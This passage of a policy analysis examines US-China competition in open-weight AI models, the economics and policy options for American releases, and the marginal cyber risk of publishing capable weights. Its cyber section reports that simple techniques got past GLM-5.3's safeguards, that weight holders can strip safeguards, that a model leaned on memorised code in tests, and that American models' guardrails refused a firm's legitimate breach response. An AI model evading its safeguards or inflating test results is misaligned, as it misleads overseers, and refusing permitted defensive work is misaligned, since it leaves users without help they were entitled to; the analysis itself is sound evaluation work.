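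The pursuit of foreign influence explains why China offers open models abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises developing countries help with AI, largely through access to models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argued in a June 2026 article that countries which take up free Chinese models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". His article shows that some people in China hope for this influence, but not that free models produce it. Users of Qwen in Singapore or San Francisco have not obviously adopted any Chinese rules.

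Official documents support the claim that this is state policy. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee quote an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 called for helping poorer countries strengthen their AI. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing has deliberately favoured models that are cheap, open and easy to export, partly by taking central control of where companies build data centres to lower training costs. An essay in Lawfare notes that many of the same companies and countries were involved in China's earlier drive to export subsidised telecom equipment.

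Chinese openness seems to have begun as a commercial tactic rather than a central plan, and the government then backed it with money and diplomacy because it served official purposes. DeepSeek published R1 seven months before the "AI+" plan appeared, and Zhipu's leaders said they were copying DeepSeek's success. Continued openness therefore depends on companies expecting to gain more by publishing models than by selling them, and on officials thinking that the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks. Both conditions started to look less secure in 2026.

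### Signs that China may publish less

Some new Chinese licences require large business users to negotiate individual terms, and the House committees conclude that "the monetization phase has begun". A company that has already attracted many users with free models has less need to give away the next one.

Reuters reported in early July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) says the options included barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national-security offence.

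Days later President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. The day before the speech, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that beat every American competitor on a ranking for one kind of programming. Moonshot published the model's full weights on 27 July. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed it.

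Some Chinese scholars want tiered rules for publishing AI models. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed letting developers publish basic models after simply registering them. More advanced models would face export controls and a security review, and developers would in principle not publish the most sensitive ones. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea to the public.

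An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing had seemed safe until then because few people have enough computing power to use China's largest models in a way that could threaten the country. The United States does, the engineer said, but it already has stronger models of its own. That reasoning becomes less convincing as the models become more capable and cheaper to run.

On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed controls on the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on important state data and behind AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Foreigners were unlikely to get that technology anyway. The draft's controls on top-ranked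 general-purpose models and advanced agents, reported in DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), matter more to users abroad.

The proposed controls cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreign customers' use of it through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reported that some transfers have required advance registration since the day of the announcement. The controls' effect will depend largely on how officials treat developers who post weights publicly online.

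None of this had cut off access to Chinese models by late October. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could be downloaded while the draft was under discussion. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. The Global Times quoted analysts who said companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

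### What a less open China would do to the American argument

If Beijing applied the controls strictly, foreign companies could still pay to use the best new Chinese models but could no longer run them on their own computers. Chinese suppliers could then watch what customers did and cut them off, as American suppliers of closed models can. Chinese AI would lose much of its appeal to governments that fear dependence. It would also become a greater threat to those that used it anyway, because Beijing would gain power over them that it lacks over people who download weights.

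If China also withheld its best models, that would weaken the common argument that withholding American weights achieves little when an equally good Chinese model is free to download. An American decision to withhold could then keep a dangerous capability scarce for longer. Officials in both countries would have some reason to hold back, though neither side could be sure that the other would continue to.

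The same change would improve the commercial case for American open models, because companies and ministries that want to run a leading model themselves would have fewer places to get one. In *China's AI Has Winning Formula*, Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute argues that China's generosity "was always temporary". He wants America and its allies to respond by building and deploying open-weight models at scale, and thinks an American ban would be a mistake. Following his advice would help the United States win over users of Chinese models, but French or Korean developers could win them over too.

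Controls on the best models might do little to reduce China's lead in downloads. Chen's proposal would still let developers publish basic models, and most downloads are of models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Nobody can recall the copies of Qwen that people already have. A tax office that sorts its forms with a small Chinese model could keep using it, and would have no new reason to look for an American one.

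## How the United States could supply competitive open-weight models

American companies have the best closed models and most of the world's AI computing power, so they could make better open-weight models than they do. The main obstacle is financial, because a company that already sells a successful closed model has little to gain by releasing an open model that competes with it.

### Why the strongest developers publish the least

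A developer pays for training before it earns anything. Arcee AI, an American start-up, spent about $20 million on four models, the largest of which is Trinity Large, an open model released in January 2026. Leading models cost many times that amount.

A closed-model developer recovers the cost of training by charging more for each answer than the answer costs to compute. If training costs $100 million and the developer keeps $2 on every million tokens it sells, it breaks even after selling 50 trillion tokens.

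If the developer publishes the weights, any company with servers can sell the same model. Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI all host Chinese models, and competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. If competition cut the developer's margin to ten cents, the developer would need to sell 1,000 trillion tokens to break even, while other hosts took much of the traffic without paying it anything. Low prices benefit users but worry investors, and Hedlin reports that some open-weight developers have struggled to raise capital for this reason.

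The American lead in closed models is also one reason the United States lags in open ones, because an open model can take customers from its developer's paid service. A company that earns $10 billion a year from closed models would give up $500 million a year if its own free model took 5 per cent of those sales. Zhipu, by contrast, had few American customers to lose when it started publishing its main models.

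The leading American labs don't release the weights of even their older models. The Manhattan Institute attributes this partly to fear of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distilling a model through a paid service takes millions of requests, which the developer may notice, but someone with the weights can generate as many answers as they like in private.

Ramaswamy and Perault partly blame politics, arguing that talk of licensing and bans after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 made open releases look legally risky. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because American open models stayed ahead in downloads until July 2025, a year after NTIA had recommended against restrictions. Developers plan models well in advance, so the earlier fear may have had a delayed effect, but Meta kept publishing Llama models throughout.

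Free models could also reduce the money available for closed ones. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, disputes this fear, which it attributes to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI. It argues that he can't claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment needed to reach it. But both could be true, because a lab pays for its next model partly with what it earns from easy work, such as summarising emails. If that work moves to free models, customers with hard problems have to cover the whole cost.

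According to the blog, a more plausible complaint is that China is "dumping" models, in the trade sense of supplying them below cost to damage an American industry, though such claims are heavily contested.

### Why a chip or cloud company can give models away

Nvidia can profit from a free model because whoever runs it needs chips. If Nvidia spent $200 million on a model and kept 70 cents of every extra dollar of chip sales, it would recover the cost once the model brought in about $286 million of sales. That is less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue in its 2026 financial year, which was more than $200 billion. A start-up that sells only models has no chip sales to cover the cost of a free one.

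Cloud companies are in a similar position because they rent computers to people who run open models. Meta earns its money from advertising, so a free model takes few customers from its main business.

These companies don't need the model to be American, however. Nvidia sells chips to people who run Qwen, and American cloud companies host DeepSeek. Nvidia has a reason to want engineers to tune popular models for its chips rather than Huawei's. But it earns nothing extra when a customer replaces a Chinese model with an American one on the same Nvidia chips, even though that is what Washington wants.

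### American and Chinese open models

The table compares some notable American models with Chinese models from about the same time. Most large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them cheaper to run. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard licences that allow almost any use.

| Model and developer | Released | Total parameters | Used per token | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
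| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (China) | August 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT |
| Olmo 3 32B, Ai2 | November 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Trinity Large, Arcee AI | January 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot (China) | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Alibaba (China) | February 2026 | 122 billion | 10 billion | Apache 2.0 |
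| Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia | March 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion | Nvidia's own |

OpenAI's model was competitive when it came out. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, OpenAI reported 62.4 per cent, and DeepSeek reported 66 per cent for V3.1, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Developers run such tests with different software, so small differences between their reported scores mean little.

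A company that builds a product on an open model wants to know that a better version is coming. Chinese companies kept releasing better models, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* shows that the company was still using that model a year later to measure the speed of its new chip.

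Nvidia has released models more steadily. In Nvidia's own tests, Nemotron 3 Super scored 60.5 per cent on the same set of bugs, against 66.4 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen model of similar size. Nvidia also reported that Nemotron could produce text up to 7.5 times as fast as the Qwen model in one set-up. A faster model lets a host get more answers from each chip, so the host can charge less for them.

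Ai2, a non-profit institute, publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models as well as the weights, which makes them especially useful to researchers. Ai2 reported that Olmo 3 came close to a Qwen model of the same size after training on about a sixth as much text. Olmo is still too small to compete with the largest Chinese models.

The start-up Thinking Machines launched an open-weight model in July 2026. A Reuters story of 20 November, published in The Jerusalem Post as *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, lists the company's Inkling model among the American offerings, along with Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal device. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open frontier models. Semafor reported that it had also pitched the White House on a framework for open models.

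China has more leading open-model developers than the United States. According to The ATOM Project, Nathan Lambert's campaign for American open models, at least five Chinese labs release open models that match or beat the best American one. Hedlin's list of the most capable open models in September 2026 named GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese. Kimi K3 is seven times the size of Trinity Large.

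The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* put Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, within one percentage point of leading American frontier models at about a fifth of the cost. The gap can be much larger on other tests, but many customers will accept a slightly worse model for an 80 per cent saving. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese.

### The restrictions that officials considered and dropped

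Some officials wanted to restrict the Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which relied on anonymous sources, described four efforts in 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory on threats from Chinese labs, which would have discouraged American companies from using their models.
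- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accept liability for a breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that used its powers over domestic supply chains to target Chinese open models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Some of them, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, later left, and the success of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the effort.

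The four measures would have had very different effects. Zhipu was already on the Entity List and people could still download its models, although one of Axios's sources thought that listing would effectively cut off American access. The hosting order would have been much harsher. Few cloud companies could have given the guarantee, because testing cannot rule out hidden flaws.

American developers had an interest in the outcome. One source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused "the leading closed labs" of wanting the government to eliminate their competition.

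Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models, but they described their positions differently. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". OpenAI wanted a national framework for evaluating new models but did not explain how it would work.

### The letter of 24 July 2026

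Four days after the report of a possible ban, Nvidia posted *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page letter from 25 companies and organisations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising the letter.

The signatories first note that open-source software now supports most of the internet and many military and scientific systems. They argue that the United States should judge its AI leadership by how far AI spreads through factories, hospitals, farms and schools, not by "one frontier AI model". Open weights would help because organisations could use a cheap, specialised model for most jobs and pay for a frontier model only when they need one. Customers could also keep control of their data and avoid being locked into one supplier.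 Competition would extend to chips, cloud services and applications.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of published weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models can also fail or be breached, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too.

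The comparison with open-source software has limits. A programmer can read source code and correct a faulty line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so outsiders have to find problems mostly by testing. Volunteers could also improve Linux on their own computers, whereas training a competitive model takes millions of dollars.

The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets, tools and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask it not to treat all distillation as theft, since developers routinely use one model's outputs to improve another. They accept "targeted" measures against unlawful copying of closed models.

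None of the signatories promises in the letter to publish a model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that the letter also doesn't mention China. Most of its arguments apply equally to Chinese weights. For example, a hospital can save money and keep its files private with Qwen, a Chinese model. The letter therefore makes a stronger case for Americans' freedom to use open models than for the need for American ones.

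The original signatories' businesses help explain this. Nvidia sells chips and Dell sells servers. Microsoft and IBM sell cloud services, and Replit and Perplexity build products on other companies' models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups, which often want cheap models. All of them can make money from an open model no matter who trained it. Arcee and Reflection train their own models and so have more reason to want Chinese competition restricted, but they signed too, as did the French company Mistral.

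Tom's Hardware wrote that no original signatory sold access to a closed frontier model, which is true only of the signatories' own models, because Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's through its cloud service. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that the most prominent companies that did not sign, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown.

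OpenAI and Google signed the letter the next day, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Signing required little of them, since the letter does not rule out action against distillation or commit signatories to release anything. By 3 August, Microsoft's page for *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX and DoorDash. The House committees were then investigating DoorDash for its use of Chinese models.

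Anthropic did not sign. In a statement published on 27 July, it opposed a ban on open weights but wanted chip export controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests before the release of sufficiently capable models, according to Foundation Capital's summary. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, objected that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes such models good. This criticism is unfair to the chip proposal, which would limit Chinese developers without restricting what American developers publish.

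### Paying for better models

American companies choose Chinese models for their price, their performance and the freedom to customise them. American open-weight models already offer that freedom, and competition among hosts keeps their price close to the cost of running them. The main thing American developers lack is a reason to train models that perform better for the same running cost, and to keep replacing them with newer ones.

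Public computing power would reduce the cost of training. The ATOM Project calls for American open-model labs to have at least 10,000 leading-edge chips each. Renting 10,000 chips at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour would cost about $219 million a year, before salaries and data. The government might therefore be able to afford to match China's best open models, though matching the best American closed models would cost far more.

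Ramaswamy and Perault propose a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give researchers and start-ups affordable computing, data and testing tools. Like NAIRR, the institute could spread computing too thinly for anyone to train a leading model. The chairmen of the two House committees have made a narrower request, for the administration to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources. The government can also concentrate its help, as it did in August 2025, when the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2 for open scientific models.

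Hedlin wants the government to use an advance market commitment, a promise to pay for a product that does not exist yet. Donors used one to encourage companies to supply pneumonia vaccines to poor countries. For AI, officials would set performance and safety criteria and pay American developers whose open models met them. The payments would replace the revenue that developers lose by publishing weights. Hedlin thinks the program would cost tens of billions of dollars.

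A fixed target can be out of date before anyone reaches it. A government that promised in January 2026 to pay for a model as good as Kimi K2.5 could have ended up buying one well behind Kimi K3. It could instead require developers to match the best Chinese open model on the day they deliver, but then they would find it harder to predict whether they would be paid.

Hedlin also wants agencies to prefer secure American open models to closed ones where they need to customise and host models themselves. Ramaswamy and Perault ask mainly for equal treatment of the two. But an agency can download an open model for free and may pay only a cloud company to run it. Purchasing would support new models only if agencies also bought services from the developer or paid it to build the next version.

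Hedlin suggests that closed-model companies sell "distillation rights" to American open-weight labs, which could then legally train on the best models' outputs. This would improve the open models cheaply and give the closed labs some income. It would also put abilities the closed labs now try to protect into weights that Chinese companies could download.

### Trading legal protection for regular releases

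The Manhattan Institute proposes that any AI lab claiming antitrust protection for security cooperation be required to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they have passed independent risk evaluations. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, so AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour, or legal protection, to work together against security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation of this kind.

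This would bring the strongest American developers into the open-weight market without a large subsidy, and the schedule would let customers plan. But the trade is voluntary, and a company that stood to lose $500 million a year in sales might decline the safe harbour. Congress would also have to define "capable" so that a lab could not meet its obligation by releasing a model nobody wanted.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that the government instead require large labs to publish small "analog" models distilled from their largest ones. These models are mainly meant to let outsiders study safety, but small models are also the ones people download most. Labs could not decline a requirement as they could a voluntary trade, but it would take release decisions away from developers, contrary to the Action Plan.

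Ramaswamy and Perault want to protect open-model developers from liability when others misuse their models. That would remove one reason not to publish, but would not pay for training.

### What Congress has proposed

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026. According to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), it would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to the use of American open models, work with companies to remove them, and publicly compare American models with those of foreign adversaries on cost, performance and adoption. Better information might lead more people to use good American models, but it would not create those models.

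The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee, which investigated Chinese models, went further in November. Smalley reports that their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for showing where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing an AI product's components. The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They found that companies were choosing Chinese models for their price and performance, but only about one of the 11 pages of recommendations covers building an American alternative. Most of the other pages cover tracking, security and penalties.

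Restrictions on foreign competitors would move some American customers to American models, and the added revenue could help pay for better ones. In the meantime, those customers would have fewer models to choose from and probably higher bills. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that American start-ups would bear most of the cost. A ban would also do little to spread American models abroad, since a bank in Nairobi, for example, could keep using Qwen.

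By November the administration was considering a milder measure, Reuters reported, that would require American companies to disclose publicly which Chinese models they use. The aim was to discourage reliance on those models without angering industry or Beijing. Under such a rule, Cursor's customers would have known from the start that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Some might have left, but Cursor would still have needed an American model that was as good and as cheap to build on.

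## What a release adds for attackers, defenders and rival states

An American open-weight model good enough to win users from Qwen or GLM would also be available to criminals and foreign armies. The relevant harm is the release's marginal risk, meaning the damage attackers could do with the new model beyond what they can already do with the best public one. This reasoning justifies a release only when the model is no better than what is already public, though advocates often use it to defend open weights in general.

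### A model that matches GLM-5.3 and one that is ahead of it

In the autumn of 2026 the strongest open-weight model for hacking was Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Suppose an American company publishes a model that is just as good at hacking and costs the same to run. Criminals who want such a model already have one, so if they do $100 million of damage a month with GLM-5.3, they will still do about $100 million a month after the American release.

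Suppose the company publishes a model six months ahead of GLM-5.3, and each month of lead lets attackers do an extra $10 million of damage a month. Just after the release, they do an extra $60 million a month. The extra damage shrinks as Chinese open models improve, and it reaches zero when they catch up six months later. It averages $30 million a month over that time, for a total of $180 million.

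| Lead over the best public model | Extra damage per month at first | Total extra damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| 3 months | $30 million | $45 million |
| 6 months | $60 million | $180 million |
| 12 months | $120 million | $720 million |

If each month of attackers' lead adds k dollars to monthly damage, a lead of m months adds km²/2 dollars of damage in total. Doubling the lead quadruples the damage, because attackers have a bigger advantage and keep it for twice as long.

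The dollar amounts are invented, and real damage would not follow such a smooth curve. Some of the damage would also outlast the lead. A spy who breaks into a ministry's network during those six months may stay there for years, regardless of which models others can download by then.

The example also assumes that Chinese developers improve at the same speed whether or not the American company publishes its model's weights. If it does publish them, Chinese developers could build on the American model and release a better one than they otherwise would have. The American lead would then disappear immediately, and the best public model would be more capable from then on.

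### How far open models trail closed ones in hacking

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

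AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in skills such as breaking into websites, cryptography and working out how a program functions without its source code. The easiest need only a technical background, while the hardest usually require someone with at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older.

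AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack by themselves. One of its simulated company networks has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to break into fully, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks because it has few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so the test is better for comparing models than for predicting what would happen to a real company.

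The two open Chinese models were cheaper to use than Opus 4.5. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was worse at hacking than GLM-5.2, but a criminal with $1,000 could make more than 800 attempts with it and only about 20 with GLM-5.2. This complicates the claim that a matching model adds nothing, because an American model no more skilled than GLM-5.3 could still help attackers if it were much cheaper to run.

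AISI warned against assuming that open models would keep up with closed ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded, and neither open model in its test had matched them.

Mythos Preview stood out for its ability to build exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker might be able to use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried less about the model's skill at finding flaws than about its ability to turn them into building blocks for an attack, such as a way to read memory that should be hidden, and combine several into a complete break-in. Anthropic gave this ability as a main reason for limiting the model's release.

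CAISI uses a test called ExploitBench to measure how well a model can develop a working exploit from a known vulnerability, and records which milestones the model reaches. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of a joint British and American test in July. CAISI scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32 per cent, higher than GLM-5.2.

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later. By Zhipu's own figures, the model had caught up with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can detect vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu claimed 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5. In a separate six-hour test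 of attack-building, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. GLM-5.3's score can't be compared directly with CAISI's score for Kimi K3, because the two testers may have given the models different tools and amounts of time.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Anthropic reported its own tests on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. When they posed as attackers, simple techniques got round the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

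Anthropic sells closed models, so it had an interest in that result, but the comparison is still useful for judging an American release. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so publishing a frontier model's weights adds much more risk than selling access to the same model.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route into a network and recover when something failed (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

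Irregular also found that models can do better on many tests of this kind by remembering published code. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on a remembered copy of the original code, which makes it easier to notice what has changed. An attacker looking for a new flaw in a company's private software would not have that help. Irregular had seen closed models do the same thing, so the problem may inflate the scores of both open and closed models more than it distorts the gap between them.

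Two further estimates show how much the gap depends on the measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several hacking tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the gap in general ability, not just hacking.

| Who estimated the gap | Open model | What they compared | Gap |
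|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Building complete exploits | About 5 months |
| CAISI, as reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |

The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee concluded in November that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. That conclusion fits the exploit results but not Epoch's, which put GLM-5.3 at least six months behind. The size of the lead matters because, by the formula above, giving away a seven-month lead is about three times as dangerous as giving away a four-month one.

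All these estimates compare announced models, so they leave out any stronger models that American or Chinese laboratories have finished but not announced.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The calculation so far includes only the harm a release could cause, but a release may also prevent damage. Software companies can use a model that finds flaws to fix their products before anyone attacks them.

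In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that releasing American models, whether closed or open, helps defenders more than attackers. He points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software, which they can check before release. He also thinks defenders have more room to improve. A skilled team of attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional methods, so AI adds less to what it can do. By 2026, AI that writes convincing scam messages had been available for a few years without transforming crime.

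Saxe concludes that developers should offer their models' strongest hacking abilities widely through closed services, where they can watch for abuse, since attackers will tend to avoid a service that monitors them. He also concludes that American companies should release stronger open-weight models. He admits that this would "give attackers more capability in the shadows", but thinks it is worse for companies in democracies to run Chinese models that can execute commands on their servers.

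His first conclusion follows from his argument about defenders. The second depends mostly on how dangerous Chinese models are to the people who use them, and nobody had produced solid evidence of a planted backdoor in one. If that danger is small, the case for accepting stronger attackers is much weaker.

Defenders sometimes need open weights. When Hugging Face was dealing with a breach, guardrails on American models blocked the work as hacking, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A bank may also be unable to send details of its security weaknesses to an outside company. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Graphistry, which makes tools for security investigators, found GLM-5.2 to be the first open-weight model it could recommend for work close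 to the frontier standard.

An American open model as good as GLM-5.2 would have served Hugging Face just as well and given attackers almost nothing new. But the company turned to a Chinese model because the stronger American ones refused its requests. Their developers could have solved that problem by letting verified security teams use a less restricted version, without releasing it publicly.

Zhipu tried to combine the two approaches. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company argued small organisations need powerful defensive tools too. It delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Verification can work on Zhipu's own service, but it can't restrict people who run the weights themselves. Two weeks is also a short time to repair other people's software.

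Zhipu published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. Selected defenders received Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. These numbers support Saxe's claim that defenders can use the technology on a large scale, but a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it.

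Fixing software flaws can take much longer than finding them. If a new model found 5,000 flaws and maintainers could fix 300 a month, fixing them all would take almost 17 months, longer than any measured gap between open and closed models.

These numbers are invented, and maintainers could fix the most serious flaws first. But if repair is anywhere near that slow, a head start of five or six months is not enough to fix everything a new model can find.

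Both sides can cite a backlog like this. An advocate of release could say that a few approved companies cannot repair the world's software, and that thousands of volunteers with a free model would write fixes faster. An advocate of withholding could answer that volunteers already lack time to read the reports they have, and that each new model release gives attackers the same list of unfixed flaws. The second argument is stronger when the model is more capable than any already public. Attackers need only one flaw that works, while maintainers have to check that each fix doesn't break the program. Users then have to install the fix, and until they do, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new and use it against them.

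A break-in takes more than a software flaw, though. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get the right people to visit the site and then find a way to profit from their files. Axios likewise found in June that attackers' skill still limited what they could do with open models.

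Lambert had gone further a few weeks earlier. More than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April. He thought that release would have increased attacks by accelerating existing trends. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". At the end of the month he wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive change in how everyone works with software.

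Lambert's earlier test was reasonable, but a month is too short for it. Victims can take months to discover a break-in, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. The disclosures are also inconclusive, because defenders often found the disclosed vulnerabilities first.

In a more direct case, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days, in late September and early October 2026. Citing public reports, the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee write that the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing networks' defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees call this an "early warning".

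The attack is good evidence that attackers use open weights against important targets, but weaker evidence that the newest models are to blame. The model came from DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro had done worse than GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests, and the attacker used it through a tool that organised the work. A skilled person might have broken into the same banks without AI, though more slowly. The case also fits the marginal-risk argument, because an American open model no better than DeepSeek's would have given this attacker nothing new.

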